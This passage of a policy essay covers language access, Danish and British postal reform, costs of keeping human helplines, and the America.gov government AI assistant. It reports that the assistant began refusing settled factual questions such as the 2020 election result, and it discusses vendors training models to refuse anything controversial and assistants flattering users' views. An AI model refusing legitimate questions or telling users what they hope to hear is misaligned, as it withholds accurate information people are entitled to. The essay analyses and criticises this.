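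Making a complaint has also become harder. LEP.gov used to collect links to each agency's complaint process, and by January 2026 no single portal had replaced it, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A bill introduced that month would require the attorney general to set up a system for complaints about language barriers. HUD also redesigned its form for reporting housing discrimination and offered it only in English. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 78 other groups objected that this shuts out 9% of the public, according to *NFHA Leads 79-Organization Coalition Opposing HUD's English-Only Discrimination Complaint Form* (Smith, 2026). This is a particularly bad form to leave untranslated, because tenants whose landlords exploit their limited English can't use it to report them.

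### Unity, assimilation and cost

Bondi's main reasons for the change were that a shared language unites the country, that people who learn English can take a fuller part in national life, and that English-only services are cheaper and more consistent.

No study can settle the argument from unity. A majority may reasonably want the state to have one official language, and Bondi's memo leaves people free to speak whatever they like in private. But a country can make the English text authoritative and still provide translations for people who can't read it. NILC's *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), a commentary from an immigrants' rights organisation, also objects that the president had no authority to choose a national language. Congress has debated choosing one but has never done so.

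The argument from assimilation is easier to test, and part of it is sound. In *Immigrant Integration in the United States* (2023), Blake Heller and Kirsten Slungaard Mumma studied adult English classes in Massachusetts that had more applicants than places and admitted students by lottery. Attending the classes raised people's earnings by about $2,400 a year, or 56%, and more than doubled the share who registered to vote. Heller and Slungaard Mumma estimated that the extra tax revenue would eventually cover the cost of the classes.

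So learning English can increase earnings substantially. But these people had already queued for a class, and many would have stayed in the queue without the lottery. They lacked a place in a class, and taking away a translated tax form wouldn't have given them one. If learning English can raise adults' pay by half, they already have a strong reason to do it, and an English-only benefits page that they might see twice a year is unlikely to add much.

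Bondi suggested that agencies consider spending their savings on teaching English. But in the same month, according to Education Week (2025), the administration was withholding $890 million meant to help pupils learn English, and it proposed to end that funding for the 2026–27 school year. It released the withheld money a few weeks later. If assimilation is the aim, the government should teach English first and reduce translation as fewer people need it.

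The cost argument was never very strong for services where misunderstandings are expensive. In 2002 the White House budget office estimated that language help would add about 0.5% to the cost of an average healthcare visit. Some of that cost is offset by savings when patients understand their treatment.

### What language help changes

A San Francisco hospital put a telephone with two handsets beside every bed so that a patient and a doctor could talk through a professional interpreter. *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital* (Leah Karliner and colleagues, 2017) compared patients over 50 before and after the change. Among those with limited English, the share who returned to hospital within 30 days fell from 17.8% to 13.4%. It did not fall among English speakers, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. After paying for the interpreters,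 the hospital saved an estimated $161,000 a month. Patients weren't assigned at random, so something else that affected only people with limited English could explain part of the drop.

The quality of language help matters. For *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012), Glenn Flores and colleagues recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors and judged which could have affected the child's treatment. These made up 12% of errors with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained ones, such as relatives, and 20% with no interpreter. Among professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%. By this measure, using an untrained interpreter was no safer than having none, and an agency that switches on an untested translation feature is taking a similar chance.

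Help with applications also raises benefit take-up. In *Public Health Insurance, Program Take-Up, and Child Health* (2007), Anna Aizer studied how California used community groups to help families apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Where bilingual helpers were nearby, new enrolments rose by roughly 5% among Hispanic children and 6% among Asian children, relative to other children in the same neighbourhoods. The helpers explained the process as well as translating it, so translation alone might achieve less. An assistant that explains the rules in Spanish would resemble their help more than a translated form would.

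Language help can change election results. The Voting Rights Act requires counties where a language group passes a size threshold to provide ballots in that group's language. In *Translating into Votes* (2011), Daniel Hopkins compared places just above that threshold with similar places just below it. He found that Spanish-language help increased turnout among citizens who spoke little English. In California's 1998 vote on ending bilingual education, it also reduced support for the proposal in heavily Spanish-speaking neighbourhoods. Politicians therefore have a stake in who gets language help, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to those in office.

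### Cheap translation without a duty to provide it

Bondi's memo encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" for people with limited English. It doesn't explain what responsible use would involve, as Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) also points out. The government's existing guide to translation technology was much stricter. It told agencies not to rely solely on machine translation and said that "all translations should be checked by a competent human translator" (quoted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*).

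Checking now accounts for nearly all of the cost of a machine translation. Suppose a human translator charges 20 cents a word to translate and 10 cents a word to check a machine's draft. A 500-word notice would cost $100 to translate by hand. A language model can draft it for about a penny, but the check costs $50. If the agency sends the notice to 10,000 people, that is half a cent each, so it has little excuse for skipping the check. But if an assistant writes 10,000 different answers of 100 words, checking them all would cost $100,000. The old guide's rule can't work for live conversation, which needs the same testing and sampling as a Welsh assistant would. An agency that can simply offer English doesn't have to do either.

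The best argument for an English-only assistant is that people can now translate for themselves. A free app can turn an English answer into Punjabi in seconds, and it covers more languages than any agency would. For a question about office hours, this works well and is better than the translated leaflets of 2000. For a benefit claim, it moves the risk onto the claimant. She has to give details of her health to the app's maker and translate her own replies into English for a form she signs. If the app leaves a condition out of the agency's answer, neither the agency nor the app's maker is likely to repay what she loses. Bondi's note that only the English version is authoritative similarly puts the risk on people who rely on official translations. Any protection from penalties for people misled by a chatbot should therefore also cover people misled by an agency's translations.

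A lower price makes a service easier to provide, but it doesn't give an agency a reason to provide it to people the government has decided not to prioritise. Most of the American duties that have lasted are ones Congress wrote into statutes.

| Duty | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies plan for users with limited English | Executive order, 2000 | Revoked |
| Organisations with federal money avoid unjustified unequal effects | Agency rules under Title VI | Justice Department told agencies not to rely on them |
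| State food-aid offices use bilingual staff where many poor households need them | Food and Nutrition Act | In force |
| Schools help pupils overcome language barriers | Equal Educational Opportunities Act | In force, with guidance withdrawn |
| Some counties provide ballots in other languages | Voting Rights Act | In force |
| Agencies communicate effectively with disabled people | Rehabilitation Act | In force |

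Statutes, however, become outdated. The ballot rule covers Spanish and the languages of Asian Americans, Native Americans and Alaska Natives, so a county has no duty under it to Arabic or Haitian Creole speakers, even if thousands live there. A coverage mandate for an AI assistant would be better without a list of languages. It could use a threshold like the one in the 2002 guidance, have an independent body recount the speakers every few years, and guarantee an interpreter to anyone whose language falls below the threshold and whose income or health depends on the answer. It should also let people complain to somebody outside the agency, as Welsh speakers can, on a form they can read.

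## Letters in Denmark and Britain and the people who stay offline

A right to an interpreter or a paper form is of little use once an agency stops answering its phone and sending letters. Denmark and Britain have had to decide how much of the postal service to keep for people who still depend on it after most others have moved online.

### How Denmark replaced its postal duty

Denmark's post carried nearly 1.5 billion letters at its peak and 110 million in 2024, according to Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025). By then the state was paying PostNord, the national operator, for the net cost of delivering everywhere. *Denmark's postal reform*, an article from the UN's postal agency, the UPU, puts the payment at about 150 million kroner in 2023. That is roughly one krone, or 16 US cents, for each letter sent that year.

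Denmark's new Postal Act took effect in January 2024 and ended the requirement for a designated operator. Any licensed company can now deliver letters. One that operates nationwide must offer at least one letter or parcel product at the same price across the country, but the law doesn't limit the price. The state still arranges post for blind people, small islands and international mail, and the transport minister can appoint and pay an operator if the market fails to cover the country.

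A transport ministry official told UPU that "the USO was not abolished", because EU law still makes the state responsible for universal service. Letters still reach the whole country, but no particular company has to keep delivering most of them. PostNord (2025) cited the end of its duty and falling letter volumes when it announced that it would leave the letter business. It delivered its last letter on December 30, 2025.

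Dao, a company that already distributed newspapers and parcels, took over and had a bad start. B.T.'s *Klager over forsinkede breve er faldet fra 15.000 til tæt på nul* (2026) reports that Dao received about 15,000 enquiries about delays in January 2026. The late post included bank cards, driving licences and letters to elderly people. Dao's machines couldn't read many of the addresses, so a queue built up while staff read them by hand. The company hired more people, and by July its director said complaints were close to zero. The banks' trade association also said its members no longer reported problems.

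The problems with sending letters took longer to fix. PostNord's red street boxes were gone, and Dao spent the summer installing more than 1,600 new boxes inside shops (Martinsen (2026), in *Dao*). It did not announce until October that all those shops would sell the codes that have replaced stamps (Martinsen (2026), in *Sker 1.6000 steder*).

Copenhagen's city government ended its contract with Dao in August, citing its need to monitor suppliers and ensure decent pay and working conditions. B.T.'s *Københavns Kommune stopper brug af Dao til omdeling af breve* (2026) reported that each department must find its own carrier for the time being. The minister has not had to intervene, and the state now pays less than it did. The evidence so far suggests that letter delivery has continued under the Danish reform, after a difficult winter for people waiting for letters.

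### Compulsory digital mail

Danish public bodies had stopped sending most of their letters on paper years earlier. Since 2014, residents aged 15 or over have had to receive official mail in an online mailbox called Digital Post unless they are exempt. They must also read it, according to lifeindenmark.dk's *Digital Post*, the official guide in English. Public bodies sent 253.8 million messages this way in 2025 (Agency for Digital Government's *Digital Post User-Data*), nearly three times the number of all paper letters that year. By moving its mail online, the government had removed much of the demand that had kept letters cheap.

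Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Sagsbehandlingsvejledning om Digital Post* (2025), the digital agency's guidance for caseworkers, sets out the grounds for exemption:

- a cognitive disability, which can include trouble remembering how to log in;
- a physical disability;
- no computer or tablet at home;
- emigration, or no fixed address;
- limited Danish, or dyslexia;
- practical difficulty in getting the electronic ID;
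- no adequate internet connection;
- other very special circumstances.

The applicant signs a declaration that at least one ground applies but needn't say which. Officials may not check it, though a false declaration can be a crime. Since June 2023, exempt people have also had a right to an alternative wherever a public body requires an online form.

These rules are generous but awkward to use. An applicant normally has to go to a municipal office or send somebody with a signed authorisation. The guidance says that a smartphone doesn't count as a computer, but the English page lists smartphones among the devices an applicant must not have, so someone who owns only a smartphone could qualify and never find out. A person with limited Danish can get a paper letter, but the exemption doesn't entitle them to one in a language they read.

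In the first quarter of 2026, 238,479 people were exempt from Digital Post and 4,860,331 were registered, so about 4.7% were exempt. The national share was 4.4% in the second half of the year, according to Bornholm.nu's *2.361 bornholmere er fritaget for Digital Post* (2026). It was 7.0% on the island of Bornholm, where 42.8% of people aged 85 and over were exempt.

More people stay offline than these figures suggest. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Faktaark*, based on a 2025 survey of 4,015 people, estimates that 6.5% of the population don't use public digital services at all and another 10% use them with difficulty. Of those who don't use them, 43% are 75 or older, and only a third are exempt. The other two-thirds are roughly 220,000 people, most of whom are presumably still required to read mail they never open themselves. The survey stopped at age 89, so it probably misses some of the people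 least likely to be online.

Many of these people rely on relatives, who can act for them online with a digital authorisation. But only 47% of people who struggle know about this option, compared with 64% of everyone else. And 7% of those who struggle have no close relative, compared with 3% of everyone else. A son who opens his mother's official mail also learns about her debts and hospital appointments, which she may want to keep private.

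The same agency's survey found that 81% of citizens were satisfied with Digital Post, which is possible even if the system leaves out a few hundred thousand people.

Finland made digital mail the default in April 2026, and the number of users rose by more than 800,000 in two weeks, according to Suomi.fi's *A legislative amendment made digital mail the default* (2026). By October, Social Democratic members of parliament were asking the government to reassess whether some people were missing important official decisions (Demokraatti's *Kansanedustajat*, 2026).

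### Britain's reduced second-class post

Britain kept its universal service obligation but lowered the standard. Ofcom's *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025) allowed Royal Mail to deliver second-class letters on alternate weekdays, instead of six days a week, from July 28, 2025. Second-class letters must still arrive within three working days, and Royal Mail must still deliver first-class letters from Monday to Saturday.

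Royal Mail delivered 14.3 billion letters in 2011/12 and 6.6 billion in 2023/24, when it lost £348 million. Ofcom estimated that the change could save £250 million to £425 million a year. It also cut the targets for on-time delivery, from 93% to 90% for first class and from 98.5% to 95% for second class, and added a rule that 99% of mail must arrive no more than two days late. The new rule is useful because a 95% target doesn't limit how long the other 5% can take.

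Ofcom based the decision partly on research in which most users said they didn't need six-day delivery for most letters and cared more about price and reliability than speed. While consulting on the change, Ofcom noted that only 4% of users expected it to affect them very significantly. In a country of about 55 million adults, that could be two million people, and it matters a lot whether they are ill or simply impatient for their post.

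Recipients also have little say in how their letters are sent. A patient waiting for a hospital appointment, for example, doesn't choose the postage. Large organisations such as banks and the NHS send 63% of letters in bulk. These letters fall outside the universal service but go out on the same delivery rounds, and Ofcom changed the rules for bulk mail to match.

| Period | First class on time | Target | Second class on time | Target |
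|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 75.7% | 93% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| April to June 2026 | 85.0% | 90% | 91.4% | 95% |
| July to September 2026 | 82.5% | 90% | 87.2% | 95% |

The annual figures come from Ofcom (2026) and the quarterly ones from Ingham (2026), in *Royal Mail set to miss first-class delivery target for fourth year*. They can't yet show whether the reform works. Royal Mail began the new delivery pattern only in June 2026, after an agreement with its union, and has put off part of the overhaul until after Christmas, according to EconoTimes' *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (2026). First-class punctuality is 9.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and the company expects to meet its targets from April.

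Penalties haven't made Royal Mail deliver on time so far. Ofcom fined the company £21 million for its performance in 2024/25. Its improvement plan involves investing £500 million over five years, or £100 million a year. If meeting the targets costs anything like that, Royal Mail has spent less by missing them and paying the fine.

### Why the cost per remaining user rises

A postal worker's round costs nearly as much when half the houses have no letters, so each letter costs more to deliver as volumes fall. Telephone helplines work the same way. For example, a benefits office might pay £2 million a year for its line's premises, systems and minimum staffing, plus £4 for each call (these figures are invented).

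| Calls a year | Fixed cost | Cost of the calls | Total | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | £2,000,000 | £4,000,000 | £6,000,000 | £6 |
| 500,000 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 | £4,000,000 | £8 |
| 100,000 | £2,000,000 | £400,000 | £2,400,000 | £24 |
| 20,000 | £2,000,000 | £80,000 | £2,080,000 | £104 |

The office now spends about a third of what it spent when everybody called, saving £3.92 million a year because other people stopped calling. Their leaving also raised the cost of each remaining call to £104, and a finance ministry that sees that figure will want to close the line despite the saving.

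The callers have changed too. If 15,000 of the original million calls came from people who couldn't use any other channel, those people made 1.5% of the calls then and make 75% now. In Denmark, the people left behind are disproportionately old, and many of the grounds for exemption concern disability. The Danish figures don't cover income, though some people without a computer can't afford one. The remaining calls probably take longer too. If each one costs £12 to handle instead of £4, the figure in the last row becomes £112 per call.

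Managers can make this worse by trying to save money. If the office shortens its hours, some people who could have gone online will do so, and the cost per call will rise again. A cap on the cost per user, like the one in British broadband, would eventually close the line even while its total cost was falling.

Dao spreads the cost of each delivery round over newspapers, parcels and letters, which suggests that government offices could share a phone line. Five offices with 20,000 calls each would spend £10.4 million on separate lines. If a shared line had a fixed cost of £3 million, the same 100,000 calls would cost £3.4 million, or £34 each. The staff would know less about each benefit, so they would need to pass difficult cases to specialists.

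A government's AI assistant is likely to reduce calls to the telephone line faster than a website did, because it can hold conversations that used to require a person. It may also help some people who couldn't use websites, such as someone who can't navigate menus but can ask a question aloud, so the group with no digital option could shrink. But the line would also have to serve people who got stuck using the assistant, because it declined to advise them or gave an answer they think is wrong. A Danish-style exemption wouldn't help them, since they aren't offline.

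### Promises to keep people available

Some governments have said their assistants won't replace staff. When Singapore began testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026, its technology agency and Public Service Division said it was not a replacement for helplines or officers who speak with the public (CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026)). That statement was about a trial, and it doesn't commit the government to any opening hours or staffing once the trial ends.

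South Africa's promise is narrower. Its public service minister said a new chatbot in nine official languages "does not replace human judgement" (ITWeb, *DPSA intros multilingual AI chatbot*, 2026). An agency could keep that promise and still close its telephone line, because officials would still decide cases even if the public could no longer discuss those cases with them.

There is little direct evidence so far of governments closing phone lines or offices because of AI. The nearest British case was in March 2024, when the tax authority, HMRC, announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for about half of each year and direct callers to online services, including a simple digital assistant. It dropped the plan a day later after protests. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration planned to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000 and gave an AI agent part of its telephone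 work, but the cuts also had wider political reasons.

PostNord, which is owned by the Swedish and Danish states, has gone further. It closed its telephone customer service in Denmark at the start of 2026 and, after criticism, promised changes in September (Hougaard (2026), in *Efter B.T.-artikler*). One customer, who had waited more than six weeks for a parcel, called its chatbot "completely useless" (Hougaard (2026), in *Efter en måned er Jannicks PostNord-pakke stadig ikke ankommet*). A benefit claimant who got no better help could miss her rent, which is more serious than a lost parcel.

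Replacing staff may also save less than expected. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area*, argue that British departments overestimate the gains from automating contact with citizens, and that back-office work offers more. They advise government on such projects as consultants, so they have an interest in the question. But their claim fits the telephone example, where eliminating the last 80,000 calls saves only £320,000 because the fixed cost remains.

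### What a legal right should cover

The main argument against a legal right to a human channel is its cost. In the example, the line costs £2.08 million a year, or about £139 for each call from somebody with no alternative. That money could pay for interpreters or better testing of the assistant. A statute that guaranteed a telephone line could also keep it in use after it became obsolete, in place of a channel that its users would prefer.

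The case for a right is that these callers are easy to drop, because they are few, their cost per call keeps rising, and they are badly placed to complain. £139 is also small compared with what can depend on a call. In the earlier example of a benefit worth £600 a month, a claimant who can't reach anyone for three months loses £1,800 that the legislature meant her to have. A right is worth its cost for decisions about income, health, housing or legal status, but probably not for questions about library opening hours.

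In Denmark, fewer than one person in twenty is exempt, even though officials can't check an applicant's declaration, which is some reassurance about demand. The number is low partly because applicants have to go to the municipal office, so more people would use a right that was easier to claim. An agency could control the expense by having people try the assistant first, as long as anybody can leave it by asking once and people who can't use it can skip it.

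The right also needs a time limit, because an agency can keep a phone line open and still leave callers waiting for an hour. From January 1, 2027, California will give customers the right to reach a human agent within 15 minutes or by appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A benefits office could adopt the same limits. The appointment option would suit a small shared team that can't staff for every busy period. Royal Mail's record suggests that the penalty for missing the limit should exceed what the agency saves by missing it, but fining a public body mostly moves taxpayers' money from one public budget to another. Publishing waiting times and extending claimants' deadlines whenever the agency keeps them waiting would probably work better than a fine.

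Finally, the person who answers must be able to look at the case and correct it. Staff who read out the assistant's reply would only repeat its mistakes. The law should also guarantee contact with a person without specifying that it be by telephone, because the claimant with the back injury can't hear a phone call. She needs an office with a Punjabi interpreter or a letter from a member of staff, which has to arrive before her deadline.

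## America.gov and contested political questions

A duty to provide answers in Welsh, in captions or on paper doesn't determine how to answer a political question. The United States government faced this problem on September 29, 2026, when it launched America.gov and the new assistant contradicted the president the same day.

### One website for federal services

President Trump created the National Design Studio in August 2025 to make federal services easier to use and better looking, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The studio, led by Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia, built America.gov, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The site's assistant uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites, as Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. Each answer links to its sources.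 Users can upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means.

People can speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). French is an odd third choice if the aim is to help those who most need another language, because far more US residents with limited English speak Chinese or Vietnamese. Offering even three languages fits awkwardly with the Justice Department's later guidance that agencies should strive to operate solely in English.

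For now the assistant only gives information. From early 2027, users should be able to enrol in Medicare and complete other applications through the site. Kniep (2026) reports in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* that the State Department wants most Americans to apply for passports there by the end of 2027.

Trump signed an executive order at the launch that sets rules for federal agencies:

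- They must connect every online service with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing and the services of the military and intelligence agencies.
- They must use Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service.
- They must keep telephone, postal and walk-in service.
- They must not create a central system of records about Americans.

The budget office has until December 28 to tell agencies how to do this. Trump promised in the same order that the AI used with the site would be accurate, reliable and transparent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026).

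The promise to keep human channels is welcome, but it rests only on an executive order, as did the language duty that Trump revoked. The administration also regards those channels mainly as an expense. A month earlier, the budget director, Russell Vought, called telephone, in-person and paper contact "more costly and often less secure" in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026).

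A chat window also doesn't speed up the slow systems behind it. Robles (2026) reports in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* that in October a group of former government technologists proposed rebuilding the systems that determine eligibility for benefits and handle enrolment.

### The first two days

Reporters asked the assistant about politics almost immediately. The table combines the Associated Press (AP) tests that Stan describes with tests in Lotz (2026), the Axios article *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, and the AFP report *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

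| When | Who asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, at the launch | AP and Axios | It answered that Joe Biden won in 2020, that fraud didn't change the result and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii |
| Tuesday, while Trump was still speaking | AP | It began refusing "political questions" |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | Axios reporter | It refused to discuss the 2020 result, the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, or Obama's birthplace |
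| Wednesday morning | Her colleague in Arkansas | It answered that Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| Wednesday | AFP | It refused a question about election fraud but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever |
| Wednesday, before 5 p.m. | The same Axios reporter | It answered much as it had at the launch |

The refusals described election results as "political commentary". Responses also varied with the wording of the question; an Axios journalist in Florida got one response when he asked who won and a different one when he asked what federal sources reported about who won.

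Judd Legum, a liberal journalist, called the change censorship in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026). CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale reported more cautiously that the administration appeared to have changed the assistant, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about its safeguards.

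### What could have changed the answers

A new instruction is the simplest explanation. Engineers can edit a system prompt or a filter in minutes without retraining the model, and refusals in similar words on three subjects look like the effect of one rule. The builders had already written at least one special response, since the assistant recites a rewritten version of the poem that ends Minecraft if a user types "play Minecraft". In an earlier case, in May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt.

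David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, suggested to Axios that chance could explain the different responses. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may sometimes refuse and sometimes answer a question on the edge of "too political". But chance alone fits the reports poorly. The Axios reporter and her editor each asked the same three questions in the morning and got only refusals, and the reporter then got three answers in the afternoon. If the assistant refused such questions half the time, the probability of that sequence would be 1 in 512.

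That calculation is correct only if every answer is newly generated, but America.gov may store an answer for up to two hours. One random refusal could then go to everyone who asked the same question during that time, and look like a new policy. If the editor received stored copies of the reporter's refusals, the odds rise to 1 in 64. But stored answers can't explain why the colleague in Arkansas got the election result on Wednesday, because the refusals began on Tuesday and any answer stored before then would have expired long before the colleague asked.

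Nesting also pointed out that Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently. If the site sends some questions to each, two people could get opposite responses at the same moment. This explains why colleagues got different responses better than it explains why responses changed during the day.

Several of these causes may have operated together, such as an edit that somebody later partly reversed. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the safeguards could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party. The government has not disclosed the cause. According to its privacy page, the site saves no conversations. This protects people who ask about an illness or a debt, but it also leaves journalists' screenshots as the best record of those two days.

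No official audit appears to have followed by early December. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Céline Gounder, a doctor, asked the assistant 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other health topics, and found some answers right and some wrong. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas told AFP that early analyses had found the answers were generally based on evidence, even where government records contradicted Trump.

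Those records can change as well. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its page on autism to cast doubt on the statement that vaccines don't cause it, although large studies have found no link. An assistant that relies on official pages can pick up such a change without anyone editing its instructions. Asked about January 6, 2021, it could draw on court records or on a White House page titled "January 6: A Date Which Will Live in Infamy". Ranking one above the other in its search results will affect the answer as much as a hidden instruction would.

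### The order on "woke AI"

Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, had already set two principles on bias in the models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

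The order responded to a real grievance. It cites a model, apparently Gemini in 2024, that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to political questions. People perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and even Democrats tended to do so. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the ratings moved towards the centre.

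The budget office explained how to apply the principles in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. A vendor must give the agency at least:

- its policy on acceptable use;
- a document describing the model, its training, its risks and its test results;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

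An agency that wants more detail can ask about system prompts, tests for bias and changes another company has made to the model. The memo discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Under the July order, a vendor that loses its contract for breaking the principles may also have to pay for removing its model.

One objection is that the order is not itself neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, including ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, but it names no dogma popular with conservatives. Supporters can reply that this is only an example and that the order's wording leaves room for others, but a vendor deciding what to remove will pay most attention to the examples the customer listed.

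Neutrality is also hard to measure. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they could write freely than when they had to pick from a list. A vendor can therefore pass one test and fail another. Faced with a vague rule and a financial penalty, a vendor may train its model to avoid anything controversial, since a refusal is harder to call biased than an answer, and this would make the model less useful but no more truthful.

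In a further order, published in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected to state laws that require "ideological bias" in models. He cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he argued might force models to produce false results. A cautious vendor could conclude that any comparison of results between groups is risky. That would be a mistake, because fixing errors in an assistant's Punjabi answers makes it more truthful.

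The most serious gap for America.gov is that vendors make these disclosures to agencies, and the public doesn't automatically see them. The rules are also aimed at what the vendor built. GSA could buy two neutral models and then add its own instruction not to discuss the 2020 election. That would be hard to reconcile with truth-seeking, but users would have no way of finding the instruction, and vendors would have little reason to complain about their customer.

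### Fact, policy and value

"Who won in 2020?" is a politically charged question with a settled answer. Trump and his allies lost more than 60 lawsuits over the election, some before judges he had appointed, and his attorney general found no fraud large enough to change the result. This suggests a test that doesn't depend on who currently holds office. A disputed fact can be called settled when institutions that could have reached a different answer, including some with reason to want one, examined the evidence and agreed.

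Some factual questions are still open. The White House has a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". The CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely in January 2025, but with low confidence, and other intelligence agencies have leaned toward a natural origin. On such a question the assistant should describe the evidence and the uncertainty, as the July order also requires.

Questions about official policy are different because the government's decisions determine the answer. The AP noticed that America.gov called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump calls the Department of War. *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) adopted that name as a secondary title, but only Congress can change the legal one. The assistant's answer was therefore defensible, but giving both names would have been better.

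In another order, published alongside the one on America.gov, Trump told the executive branch to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and not to acknowledge the old name. An assistant can follow that rule in its own sentences, but it still has to understand someone who types "AI", because the government can't choose its citizens' vocabulary.

Arguments about values, such as whether sick people should have to look for work, usually also contain factual claims, which the assistant can check without settling the argument.

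### Four rules for answering

In 2025, for example, Congress required many adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, with exemptions for people who are seriously ill. Most states have to start by January 2027. A user might ask a policy question, such as whether she must work to keep her insurance, or a value question, such as whether the rule is fair.

| Rule for the assistant | Who won in 2020? | Must I work to keep Medicaid? | Is the work rule fair? |
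|---|---|---|---|
| State the government's position | The answer could change with the president | The right answer, if complete | One side of the argument |
| Refuse | Withholds a settled fact | She may lose her insurance | Acceptable if it still explains the rule |
| Give the range of views | Treats a false claim as a serious alternative | Confusing, unless courts disagree | Usually the best answer |
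| Follow the user's view | Confirms whatever she believes | May tell her what she hopes | Flatters her and hides the other side |

The best democratic argument is for having the assistant state the government's position, because voters chose the government and nobody elected Google, xAI or the engineers at GSA. That argument justifies stating the government's position on policy, but it can't make a false statement true. An assistant that named one winner of the 2020 election under Trump and another under his successor would soon lose people's trust on passports as well. On questions of value, the government can fairly set out its reasons if the assistant labels them as the government's, since users may otherwise mistake an argument for a neutral summary.

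Refusing to answer political questions is usually safe for an agency, and a user who wants the election result can quickly find it elsewhere. But a filter on political topics can also block practical questions about how to meet the work rule. When Arkansas introduced a similar rule in 2018, about 18,000 people lost Medicaid within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found in 2019 that about a third of the people subject to the rule had heard nothing about it. An assistant that refused to discuss the rule would have made this lack of awareness worse.

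Overton pluralism, which means giving the range of views, suits the question of fairness. A short answer could explain that supporters think people who can work should contribute in return for help, while opponents think medical care shouldn't depend on having a job or filling in forms correctly. It should also report that Sommers and colleagues found no significant rise in employment in Arkansas, which weakens the argument that the rule gets people into work but doesn't affect the argument about reciprocity. Someone still has to decide which views to include, and public input is one way to do that.

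Following the user's view is a form of steerable pluralism, and as a general rule it is the worst of the four. A user who writes "since Trump won in 2020" doesn't need an official website to agree with her. Its one good use is helping people argue for their own views. Someone writing to her senator might ask for the strongest case against the work rule, and an assistant that helps her should help her neighbour argue the opposite just as well. If the assistant adapts its political answers to people who have signed in with Login.gov, the state may end up holding a record of their opinions.

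No single rule works for all three types of question, so the assistant should follow the evidence on facts, follow the law on policy and present a fair range of views on values. It will sometimes misclassify a question, and some of these errors do more harm than others. A woman who gets no answer about Medicaid may lose her insurance, which is much worse than getting a slightly lopsided paragraph about fairness, although a slant repeated to millions of people does matter. When the assistant can't classify a question, it should answer the factual and procedural parts and decline only the judgment.

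America.gov will soon face this problem with passports. The Trump administration requires passports to show the holder's sex at birth, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court let it enforce that policy while a lawsuit continued. A transgender applicant who asks America.gov which box to tick needs to know the current rule, what happens if they tick the wrong box, and where the lawsuit stands.

### Carrying speech and composing it

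The comparison with universal service fails here. American telephone companies are common carriers, which must serve everyone without unreasonable discrimination. They are neutral because they ignore whether a caller tells her friend that Trump or Biden won in 2020.

An assistant can't be neutral by ignoring content, because it has to write the reply. Answering means choosing which facts come first and what to call things, and even refusing to answer is a judgment that the subject is improper.

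The law also treats the two situations differently. A customer can complain when a carrier discriminates against her. But when the American government speaks for itself, the First Amendment doesn't require it to represent every viewpoint. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city accept one monument for its park and reject another, because the monuments expressed the city's own message. A court could well treat an official assistant's answers the same way. Users would then have a right to a balanced answer only if a statute gave them one.

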